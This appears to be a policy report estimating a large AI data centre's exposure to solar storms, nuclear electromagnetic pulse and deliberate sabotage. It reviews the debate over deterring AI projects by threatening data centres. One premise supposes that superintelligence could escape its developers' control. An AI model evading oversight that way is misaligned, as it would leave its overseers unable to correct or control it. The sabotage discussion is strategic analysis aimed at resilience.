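In most storms the campus would lose nothing. The table also covers a collapse like Quebec's, a longer blackout and the loss of a transformer. The longer blackout follows a scenario from a New Zealand study cited by Verma and colleagues, in which a three-day national blackout is followed by three days of restoration. The campus is assumed to get half its supply on average during the restoration. The last column is for a campus with enough generators for its full load, two days of fuel and no fuel deliveries.

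| Outcome | Loss without generators (gigawatt-days) | Loss with generators and two days of fuel (gigawatt-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance, no outage | 0 | 0 |
| Nine-hour blackout | 0.38 | 0 |
| Three-day blackout and three-day restoration | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Transformer feeding a quarter of the site lost for 128 weeks | 224 | 222 |

Nine hours at full load would use 2.9 million litres of diesel, well within a two-day stock. The longer blackout is harder to cover because the whole region would compete for fuel deliveries. If the transformer failed, deliveries could resume, but running a quarter of the campus on diesel would take about 65 tankers a day for two and a half years.

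A rough expected loss follows from a 1% yearly chance of a storm of at least the hundred-year size. Suppose such a storm has a 20% chance of causing the six-day event, which is an invented figure, and a 1.1% chance of destroying the transformer, the share of Americans who lose power in the *AGU Advances* model. Without generators the expected annual loss is

0.01 × (0.20 × 4.5 + 0.011 × 224) = 0.03 gigawatt-days

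Transformer failure accounts for nearly three quarters of it, so the dispute over damage matters more to the campus than the length of a blackout. The average also doesn't show that one storm could affect the sites in Ohio and Virginia on the same day.

### Power quality during the storm

Even without a blackout, the campus might receive distorted and unsteady power for hours. Its UPS would protect the servers from the distortion, but might repeatedly switch to battery. If voltage dipped three times within a minute, many sites could switch to backup power at the same time, as happened in Virginia in 2024.

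A mass disconnection of data centres could be more dangerous during a solar storm than on an ordinary evening. Operators would have switched on extra equipment to support the voltage, and that equipment would add to the voltage rise when the data centres disconnected. A similar rise damaged two transformers in Quebec. No solar storm has yet caused a mass disconnection of data centres.

### What a day's warning allows

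NOAA typically issues a watch about 48 hours before a storm. The fastest known eruption reached Earth in under 15 hours, and forecasters can need up to three of those hours to collect and model the data. They cannot reliably measure the eruption's magnetic direction until it passes a satellite about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. According to GAO, this gives about 40 minutes' warning, but in October 2003 it gave 14. An operator therefore knows a day ahead that a storm is probably coming, but not whether it will be severe.

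That is enough time for cheap precautions. The operator can fill the fuel tanks, test the generators, postpone maintenance on backup equipment and copy recent checkpoints to a distant region, preferably one nearer the equator. It can also agree with the grid operator on how the campus will reduce its load and reconnect afterwards.

Reducing load protects the transformer, because it starts out cooler when it carries less current and can tolerate more heat from GIC. But halving the campus's load for a day loses 0.5 gigawatt-days. GAO counted 22 storms at the top of NOAA's scale in 85 years, about one every four years. Halving the load for a day in each storm would lose an average of 0.13 gigawatt-days a year, about four times the expected loss calculated above.

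Waiting for the satellite reading makes more sense. A campus running a training job can save a checkpoint and reduce its power within minutes, which few other gigawatt-scale customers can do. If the reading indicates an exceptional storm, halving the load for a day is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the transformer by more than 0.5 / 224, or about 0.2 percentage points. The campus should reduce its load in the steps agreed with the grid operator rather than all at once.

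## Nuclear electromagnetic pulse: the 1962 test and the dispute over the power grid

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can drive currents through power lines much as a solar storm does, and it also sends out a far faster pulse that can damage electronics directly. Engineers call the whole effect a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). According to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2025), the blast, heat and ionising radiation of such an explosion do not reach the ground.

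Nobody has used HEMP as a weapon. Direct evidence of its effects on civilian equipment comes mainly from American and Soviet tests in 1962. Experts disagree about whether an attack today would black out several states for days or a whole country for a year.

### Starfish Prime and the streetlights of Honolulu

At about 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, lit up the sky over Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Some streetlights in Honolulu went out at the same moment.

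*Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), a Sandia National Laboratories study, gives the most careful account. About 30 strings of streetlights failed, roughly 1% of the local streetlights. In each string, the fault was in a coin-sized protective device beside a transformer. No bulbs burned out, and a crew could repair a string in about five minutes. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings.

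Records of the damage are poor. Investigators found records of 23 repairs, but their search did not cover every district, and crews had skipped paperwork because there were so many faults. A newspaper later reported about 300 failed lights, but 30 strings of about 20 lamps each would total 600. Other, less well-documented accounts mention burglar alarms and a lost telephone link.

Vittitoe also tested whether the pulse was strong enough to cause the damage. He put its strength at Honolulu at about 5.6 kilovolts per metre, accurate to within a factor of two. One circuit that failed, on Ferdinand Street, lay at an angle that let the voltage build up as the pulse travelled along the wires. He estimated a surge of about 950 volts on that line, which already carried up to 750. The protective devices broke down at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 volts, so the pulse was just strong enough to disable some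 strings but not others.

He rejected the theory that the flash had triggered the lights' photocells, because photocells of that kind switched only after a delay of seconds or minutes. He concluded that the pulse caused the damage, but did not claim that his analysis was rigorous, because too many details of the 1962 wiring were unknown.

Hawaii is therefore good evidence that the effect is real, but only weak evidence of how severe it would be elsewhere. The same weapon would have produced a stronger pulse over the central United States, where the Earth's magnetic field is stronger, but 99% of the lights in Hawaii stayed on.

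### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union tested over land, where long lines ran beneath the explosions. The most damaging test, in October 1962, used a 300-kiloton weapon at an altitude of 290 kilometres. Emanuelson's *Soviet Test 184* collects what is publicly known about it.

The best-documented effect is the failure of an overhead telephone line about 570 kilometres long. Currents of 1,500 to 3,400 amperes flowed in it, every surge protector fired and every fuse blew. *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, 1998), an engineering analysis by Russian scientists, calculates which parts of the pulse disabled which protective devices, so other engineers can check the reasoning. It gives the line's length as 500 kilometres.

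The evidence for the more dramatic effects is much weaker. The pulse reportedly knocked out a buried power cable 1,000 kilometres long and started a fire at a power station in Karaganda. Emanuelson doubts that a single cable could have been that long. The only support he found for the claim that the power station was destroyed was one sentence in the notes of a 1995 meeting between Russian and American scientists.

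Some military diesel generators reportedly failed during the tests, usually some time after the explosion. The pulse had punctured weak points in the insulation of their windings, and the generators' own voltage then burned through it. A data centre's generator that seems sound just after a pulse may therefore still break down under load.

### E1, E2 and E3

The pulse has three parts, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3. E1 comes first. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate. E1 reaches every place within sight of the explosion. For one at height *h*, the distance along the ground to the horizon is

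*d* = *R* × arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*))

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. For Starfish Prime, *d* was about 2,200 kilometres. Most places inside that circle would receive much less than the peak.

E2 follows and resembles the field from a nearby lightning strike. E3 begins with a blast phase, in which the expanding fireball pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside. In the heave phase that follows, a patch of hot, electrically charged air rises through the magnetic field and creates currents high in the atmosphere, which induce an electric field in the ground.

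The figures in the table come from *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks* (Brouillette, 2021), a memo by the then US energy secretary, and from the Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023).

| Part | Duration | Peak field, assessed threat (V/m) | Peak field, benchmark (V/m) | Main path into equipment | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
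| E1 | About 23 nanoseconds | 25,000 | 50,000 | Cables tens of metres long or more, and circuit boards directly | Damaged or frozen relays, controllers and communications equipment |
| E2 | About 0.7 milliseconds | 50 | 100 | Overhead lines and cables | Usually little where lightning protection is good |
| E3, blast | A few seconds | 0.04 | 0.08 | Power lines many kilometres long | Voltage disturbance, strongest thousands of kilometres away |
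| E3, heave | Tens of seconds to a few minutes | 0.025 | 0.05 | Power lines many kilometres long | Voltage collapse, distorted power, overheated transformers |

The benchmarks are twice the department's current assessment of the threat, to allow for modelling errors and future weapons. Brouillette adds in his memo that they are neither protection standards nor estimates of the risk.

### How E3 compares with a solar storm

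At 0.05 volts per metre, the heave is a million times weaker than E1, but the voltage it induces adds up along a long line, as in a solar storm. The next table applies published peak values to the 150-kilometre, 3-ohm line from the solar storm example.

| Source of the field | Peak (V/km) | Current per conductor (A) |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's once-in-a-century solar storm, northern Quebec | 8 | 400 |
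| Department of Energy, assessed threat | 25 | 1,250 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 10-megaton scenario | 35 | 1,750 |
| Department of Energy, benchmark | 50 | 2,500 |
| Former EMP Commission, southern United States | 85 | 4,250 |

The nuclear figures overstate the current in a real line, because they assume the peak field along all 150 kilometres. In one common model, the peak covers only about 1,000 square kilometres, an area roughly 36 kilometres across.

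E3 is also much shorter. A solar storm can last for hours or days, while the heave in the department's benchmark peaks after about 25 seconds and stays above half its peak for about 35. Heat takes time to build up in a transformer. If a steady current would eventually raise the temperature of a steel part by a certain amount, the share of that rise reached after a time *t* is roughly

1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

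where τ is the part's thermal time constant. Suppose τ is 10 minutes. A solar storm that holds 100 amperes for an hour produces nearly all of the final rise. A pulse of 600 amperes lasting 35 seconds reaches only 6% of a rise six times as large, so the part warms about a third as much as in the storm. All these numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the final rise is proportional to the current.

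Voltage collapse needs no such build-up, so a short, strong pulse can black out a region without overheating many transformers.

### What EPRI tested and modelled

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit body whose members supply about 90% of US electricity, began a three-year study of HEMP in April 2016. More than 60 utilities funded the study, and they had an interest in a reassuring result because they would have to pay for stronger protection. However, EPRI worked with the Department of Energy and its weapons laboratories and published its methods.

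Earlier studies had contradicted each other. Oak Ridge National Laboratory published one in 1993 that predicted little transformer damage, but in 2010 the consultancy Metatech calculated that a single explosion could damage up to 100 transformers. John Kappenman, who made the most alarming forecast for solar storms, co-wrote the Metatech study.

Horton (2019), in *Perspectives on Protecting the Electric Grid from an Electromagnetic Pulse*, told a US Senate committee how EPRI modelled E3. EPRI simulated one explosion over each of 11 locations in turn and calculated the current in every large transformer. Hundreds to thousands of transformers exceeded NERC's 75-ampere threshold, but only 3 to 14 were at risk of heat damage. Voltage collapsed across several states or more in several scenarios, but none blacked out the whole country.

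EPRI also tested the effects of E1 in the laboratory by exposing substation equipment to a radiated pulse and, separately, injecting surges into its terminals to imitate what a cable would deliver. *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System*, the final report, published in April 2019, identified digital protective relays as the main weakness. These are small computers that detect faults and signal circuit breakers to open, and surges arriving through cables threatened them more than the radiated pulse did. EPRI estimated that about 5% of the places where transmission lines end could have a damaged or disrupted relay at a field strength of 25 kilovolts per metre, and about 15% at 50.

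Each line has a relay at both ends, so if relays failed independently, about 10% of lines would have at least one faulty relay in the weaker case and 28% in the stronger one. These failures would not necessarily cause a national blackout, but they could slow recovery because operators would have to find and replace the faulty relays, perhaps without working communications. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities protected their equipment against E1.

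### The 2022 update

EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) repeated the heating study with 89 transformer models instead of five, and with the Department of Energy's new field. At the worst location, 8 transformers were at risk under the new field, compared with 49 under the Los Alamos field from the 2019 study.

The new field peaked at 50 volts per kilometre, compared with 35, but it covered a much smaller area. The argument over a single peak value therefore leaves out the size of the area affected, which is at least as important. One transformer design caused most of the increase over the 2019 results, and without it the count was similar to the earlier one.

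EPRI assumed that the grid kept operating throughout, which is the worst case for transformer heating. It concluded that the immediate loss of hundreds of large transformers was unlikely, but it did not study how losing a few dozen would affect the grid. Given the replacement times in the first section, losing 49 would still be a serious problem for the affected region.

### The case against EPRI

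The best-known critics served on the EMP Commission, which Congress set up in 2001 to assess the threat and which finished its work in 2017. In *Recommended E3 HEMP Heave Electric Field Waveform for the Critical Infrastructures* (2017), the commission objected that EPRI's fields were too low by at least a factor of three. It started from magnetic measurements that Soviet scientists had made at three places during two of the 1962 tests. Because the instruments were not where the field peaked, the commission scaled the readings up to 66 volts per kilometre at the latitude of the tests. The heave is stronger nearer the magnetic equator, so the commission raised the figure to 85 volts per kilometre for the southern United States.

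Real measurements are a strong starting point, but much of the final figure depends on the scaling and the assumed ground conductivity. The Department of Energy later chose a benchmark of 50 for ground of the same conductivity, which is higher than either field EPRI had used by 2019 and well below the commission's. No public evidence shows which is closest to the true value.

The strength of the E3 field also depends heavily on weapon size. In the five Los Alamos scenarios that Horton presented, the three weapons of 125 kilotons or less all produced an E3 field below 2 volts per kilometre. This weakens, at least for transformers, the warning in the commission's *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) that countries with only a few nuclear weapons could cause widespread, long-lasting damage. A weapon of 125 kilotons or less would still produce E1.

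A second objection is that EPRI left out power stations, nuclear reactors, local distribution networks and customers' equipment. It studied only transmission lines and substations, as Horton told the Senate. If E1 disabled the controls of many power stations, the grid would have little electricity to carry even if its transformers survived. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group convened by the US Air Force's Air University, also criticised the study in 2019. It was particularly worried about nuclear plants, which need outside power or working generators to cool their fuel.

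Pry (2021), writing for the advocacy group EMP Task Force on National and Homeland Security, argues that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would black out grids and bring down other essential infrastructure. The most extreme claim is that a long national blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. That figure became widely known through a July 2008 congressional hearing. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the novel *One Second After*, in which about nine in ten Americans die, and asked whether that was realistic. William Graham, chairman of the EMP commission, replied that a basically rural economy could support perhaps 30 million people, about a tenth of the population.

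That is a rough comparison with an earlier way of life rather than a calculation. It assumes that the whole country loses power, that engineers restore almost nothing for a year and that no help arrives from abroad. Such a blackout would certainly kill a very large number of people, but the claim depends on how long it lasts. EPRI's results don't support a year-long national outage, though the study's scope was too limited to rule one out.

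### What the pulse would do to a data centre

A building reduces E1 before it reaches the equipment inside. Shielding of *S* decibels divides the field by 10^(*S*/20). The table uses the Department of Energy guide's shielding figures and the 50-kilovolt benchmark.

| Building | Shielding (decibels) | Field inside (V/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete or masonry | Less than 10 | More than 16,000 |
| Metal on all six sides | 20–30 | 1,600–5,000 |
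| Enclosure built to the US military standard | 80 or more | 5 or less |

Metal racks and server cases reduce the field further, by an amount that depends on their gaps and openings. In Compliance's *Applying the IEC SC 77C Standards* notes that commercial companies normally cannot afford to put all their electronics in highly shielded buildings.

Even a good shield is of limited use if cables carry the surge through it. The surge from E1 reaches full strength over tens to hundreds of metres of cable. A large campus has many cables that long, including power feeds and the control wiring that connects its buildings to generators, pumps and cooling equipment outdoors. Optical fibre doesn't pick up the pulse, though metal in its sheath can. The outdoor controllers are more exposed than the chips, which are deep inside the site behind several stages of power conversion.

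Testers sort equipment failures into those that clear by themselves, those that require someone to switch the equipment off and on, and those that require repair or replacement. Even a failure of the second kind could stop a campus. When a controller went offline at Google's Dutch data centre in July 2026, staff had to restart the pumps by hand. If a cooling system needs 20 controllers and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The 5% comes from EPRI's relay estimate and is used here only as an illustration. Backup controllers may not help much, because the same pulse would hit them at the same moment.

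E3 would arrive through the grid connection. The distorted power it causes can disrupt or damage UPS units, according to the Department of Energy. A site could therefore have trouble with its backup batteries when it needs them.

Public EMP tests of modern AI hardware are scarce. *Consumer Electronics Testing to Fast-Rise EMP (VEMPS II Development)* (Ellis, 1989) describes US Army tests on consumer electronics, but a liquid-cooled rack drawing 120 kilowatts has little in common with a household device of the 1980s. The rack's chips run at about one volt, which might make them easier to damage, but its metal enclosure and power supplies would block part of the surge.

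With enough test data, an engineer could calculate the probability of failure by comparing the stress on a device with its strength. Suppose a cable is equally likely to deliver a 5-kilovolt or a 10-kilovolt surge, and laboratory tests show that 20% of controllers fail at the lower level and 60% at the higher. The probability of failure is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. Without tests, the failure rates are guesses, and so is any estimate of the loss. The durations below are invented to show how wide the range is for the reference campus, assuming it has no usable generators.

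| Outcome | Share of campus out | Days out | Loss (gigawatt-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers freeze and staff restart them | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Regional blackout, no damage on site | 100% | 14 | 14 |
| Damaged cooling and power controllers | 50% | 180 | 90 |
| Chips damaged throughout the site | 100% | 365 | 365 |

The last two rows hold only if replacements are available, but after a pulse over a large country, thousands of other owners would be ordering the same parts.

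### Local radio-frequency interference

An attacker without a nuclear weapon can still aim strong radio waves at a building. The range is short because the field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a source that produces 1,000 volts per metre at 10 metres produces 10 volts per metre at a kilometre. Walls and racks weaken the field further.

Some evidence suggests that local electromagnetic attacks can work. In 2012 a missile flown by the US Air Force and Boeing used microwaves to disable computers in buildings on a Utah test range, and criminals have reportedly used small transmitters to defeat alarms and gaming machines. No publicly known attack has stopped a data centre in this way. Such an attack would probably affect only one building, which makes it closer to sabotage than to HEMP.

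### Estimating the likelihood of something that has never happened

Storm probabilities can be estimated from past storms, but no HEMP attack is on record. If the yearly probability *p* had been constant since 1962, the chance of 64 years without an attack would be (1 − *p*)^64, which is below 5% only when *p* is above about 4.6%. The absence of attacks therefore makes a rate of one every 20 years unlikely, but the period is too short to distinguish one in a hundred years from one in a hundred thousand.

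Governments rely mainly on intelligence judgements about which states could carry out an attack and whether they would want to. Capability is easier to observe than intent because missile and nuclear tests leave traces. Intent can change within a week, and the evidence for it is usually secret, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Descriptions of the risk are also vague. The Department of Energy guide, which EPRI wrote, calls HEMP a "credible threat" to the grid and describes an E3 disturbance as an event of "extremely low probability". Both descriptions can be true, but neither gives grid operators a numerical probability.

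Expert elicitation estimates a risk by asking specialists for probabilities and combining their answers. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a nuclear conflict was to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over 21 years. Neither group has a record of correct forecasts of nuclear war, and the question did not concern HEMP.

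An analyst still has to estimate how likely such a war is to include a high-altitude explosion within reach of the campus. If that chance is between 10% and 50%, and the loss is between 14 and 365 gigawatt-days, the expected annual loss ranges from 0.0005 × 0.1 × 14 = 0.0007 gigawatt-days to 0.0024 × 0.5 × 365 = 0.44 gigawatt-days. That is a factor of about 600, although no single input varies by more than a factor of about 26.

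Scenario analysis, which the Berlin review also used, doesn't require a probability estimate. EPRI's analysis of 11 explosions is an example. But a detailed scenario can start to feel likely, which is how the 90% claim went from a novel to a congressional hearing.

Any of these methods also has to account for the fact that detonating a nuclear weapon over another country is an act of nuclear war, and the attacker would have to expect nuclear retaliation. This probably makes HEMP much less likely than sabotage, which a state can deny. Other nuclear strikes could also destroy cities, ports and power stations at around the same time, and the explosion itself would damage satellites, as Starfish Prime did. A campus with every chip intact might then have no grid power, no fuel deliveries and no staff able to reach it, and its lost gigawatt-days would be a very small part of the harm.

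## Proposals to deter AI development by threatening data centres

Some strategists expect states to sabotage data centres even in peacetime because of the AI models trained there. The best-known version of this argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the threat of sabotage would restrain every state.

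Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter AI development by threatening data centres. It is named after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still strike back. Under MAIM, a rival would attack before the AI project is finished instead of waiting to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

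### The premises and the ladder of attacks

The argument depends on six premises:

1. Superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, or would escape its developers' control and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming in time to act.
3. They can disable it or delay it substantially.
4. Each state knows roughly which projects its rivals would attack.
5. A threatened state would rather risk a conflict than let the project finish.
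6. The leading state expects all this and slows down or negotiates.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, think it could very likely steal American models if it wanted to, and expect nuclear weapons to keep deterring a state with better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could grow quickly if AI systems took over AI research entirely, which they call an intelligence recursion. The risk to a data centre depends on whether a rival government believes, correctly or not, that superintelligence would bring dominance.

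Under MAIM, attacks would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. The rival would have a chance to back down after each step. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney extends the sequence to nuclear strikes and high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and considers the later steps much less likely. The table shows what the reference campus might lose from some of these steps.

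| Step | Effect on the campus | Loss (gigawatt-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert tampering with a training run | The developer notices after ten days and returns to a clean checkpoint | 10, as wasted work |
| Open cyberattack that interrupts operation | The whole campus restarts after a day | 1 |
| Physical sabotage of equipment | Half the campus waits six months for repairs | 91 |
| Strike that closes the site | An outage as long as Bahrain's up to mid-November | 231 |
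| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Anything from frozen controllers to ruined chips | 1 to 365 |

The first three losses are based on invented durations, and the other two come from earlier examples. Most of the loss comes from the physical steps, so a forecast of "sabotage" is of little use to an operator unless it specifies the kind of sabotage.

### What rivals can see

Satellites can find a gigawatt campus but can't show which model is running on its chips. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm may matter as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 and had needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models.

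Arnold writes that a state might miss a real breakthrough, or might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. He also expects states to mislead each other about their progress.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival's project is close to superintelligence in 2% of years, and an intelligence service detects this 90% of the time. In the other 98% of years, the service raises a false alarm 5% of the time. It raises a correct alarm in 1.8% of years and a false one in 4.9%, so 73% of its alarms are false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the real event is much rarer than false signs of it.

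Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They suggest inspecting data centres and using technical checks to verify where chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand such inspections.

David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it gets them only if the threat already works. He seems right about the early stages, when states would have to rely on spying. An operator could then be attacked over a training run that isn't taking place.

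### How much one destroyed site would delay a project

A developer that loses one site can continue at others. If it works at reduced capacity during the outage and at full capacity afterwards, the delay is

share of computing lost × length of the outage

For a developer with five equal sites, losing one for six months delays the project by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. To delay the project by six months, an attacker would have to disable half of the developer's computing for a year. The formula assumes that the sites are interchangeable and that the developer cannot shorten the delay by renting replacements.

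Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can rebuild destroyed data centres, move a training run elsewhere or spread it over several places. Abecassis adds that cyberattacks rarely reach every machine. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited.

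Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also argue that a powerful state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years, which would lengthen the outage in the formula above.

The concentration of computing gives their reply some support. A 1-gigawatt site would have equalled more than half of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025, so losing one for a year could have delayed the company by about six months. The loss would have slowed American AI as a whole much less. An attacker who wanted to hold back a country would need to hit several companies' campuses, probably at around the same time.

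### Where the red line would be

Deterrence works better if both sides know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would provoke China to attack. Hendrycks has proposed setting the threshold at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

It may be hard to tell when a project crosses that line. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), insiders said AI was already writing as much as 50% of their lab's code in February 2025 and expected this to reach 75% by the end of the year, but neither figure marks an obvious threshold. Abecassis notes that a model trained to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so a developer could approach the line unintentionally.

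He also objects that the proposed line comes very late, since a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US grid, but that may be because no rival wanted to try rather than because of the threat.

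Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals could check much more easily. But the reference campus might then cross the line on the day it opened, regardless of what its owner planned to run there.

### Whether the threat deters or escalates

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage gives a state any reason to stop its AI project. The state would lose about as much by stopping as it would if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well continue.

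A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *V* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, compared with stopping, and *s* the probability that sabotage defeats the project. Let *D* be any further damage the state suffers from successful sabotage, beyond losing the project. Leaving aside the money it spends, the state does better by stopping only if

*s* > *V* / (*V* + *D*)

If sabotage causes no loss beyond the project itself, *D* is zero, and stopping is as good as continuing only if sabotage is certain to succeed. For stopping to be the better choice, sabotage must succeed more than 80% of the time if *D* is a quarter of *V*, and more than 50% of the time if *D* equals *V*.

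A state that can't be sure its sabotage will work must therefore threaten something beyond the project. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion and warns that such threats are much more likely to escalate out of control. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides choose, at least one side would gain by changing its own while the other's stayed the same.

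Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue developing AI despite the threat, but they think the threat could still push it towards less alarming research methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of development. They also think the state's rivals would learn more about its intentions if it ignored several warnings.

The attacker has to consider retaliation too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China might decide that nuclear war is a worse risk than American dominance. In a crisis, however, Arnold expects each side to fear that the other will strike first, which gives both a reason to strike early.

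MAIM also conflicts with the interests of data centre owners, who would be accepting a greater risk to their own sites for the sake of stability between states. It works only if data centres remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM would want data centres to be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to lack the strongest cybersecurity.

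*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two RAND researchers, proposes the opposite. It aims to deter conflict partly by making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack achieves less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. In the calculation above, resilience lowers *s*, which weakens MAIM but also gives an attacker less reason to strike.

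### What the 2026 strikes change

In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney objected that missile attacks on data centres were far outside accepted behaviour. That objection is weaker after the strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. Roman Kutuzov noted in the investor publication Oninvest that drones hit Amazon's sites almost exactly a year after Hendrycks and colleagues called physical strikes unlikely.

But the strikes do not test MAIM directly, because they happened in wars that had already begun and no attacker claimed to be stopping a dangerous model. They are evidence that armies are willing to hit data centres during a war, but not that China would risk nuclear war by hitting one in Texas in peacetime.

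Strikes on data centres in the war between Russia and Ukraine offer some evidence about deterrence and escalation. Ukraine struck data centres in nuclear-armed Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But strikes on Russian data centres soon followed Russia's attacks on Ukrainian ones.

Iran's strikes in the Gulf come closest to an attempt to hold back AI. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) judges that they were a deliberate but failed effort to create hesitation about the UAE's AI projects. However, Iran's intentions at the UAE sites remain uncertain.

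Iran's later threats were more specific. The Revolutionary Guards threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute. An AI campus can therefore attract threats before it has trained any models. Yasir Atalan's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026), reposted by QOSHE, reports that the Guards also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, including facilities linked to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

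### The Gladstone AI report

The most alarming public claims about how vulnerable American data centres are come from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. For their April 2025 report, they interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre executives. They also toured a data centre in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence personnel.

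They claim that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. The cost estimate comes from a special forces operator, and the outage estimate from the site's head of security, who answered "A year? Six months at least". At the reference campus's cost per gigawatt, $2 billion would buy about 53 megawatts, so the site would lose roughly 10 gigawatt-days in a six-month outage and about 19 in a year-long one.

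The estimated length is plausible because several kinds of essential equipment take more than six months to replace. Outsiders can't check the estimated cost, because the published version leaves out the method and the component, names neither source and describes no test. There are good reasons to withhold such details. Harris and Harris also report that simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, so the claim may already be out of date for some sites.

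They make equally serious claims about espionage, including that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. They cite some public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, but the broader claim relies mostly on unnamed insiders. They also warn that equipment made in China could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage.

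Coverage of the report adds little independent confirmation. Perrigo wrote *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* for TIME after seeing a redacted version, and the claim that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House came from the report's authors. The OECD's incident database entry, *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of the same claims, so the report and these two accounts of it amount to one source.

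The Gladstone report provides evidence about the vulnerability of data centres and the consequences of an attack, but much less about the threat, meaning the chance that a state will try. Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack in the United States. If it really is so cheap, this suggests that capable states have so far had reasons not to attempt it.

### AI capability and the likelihood of attack

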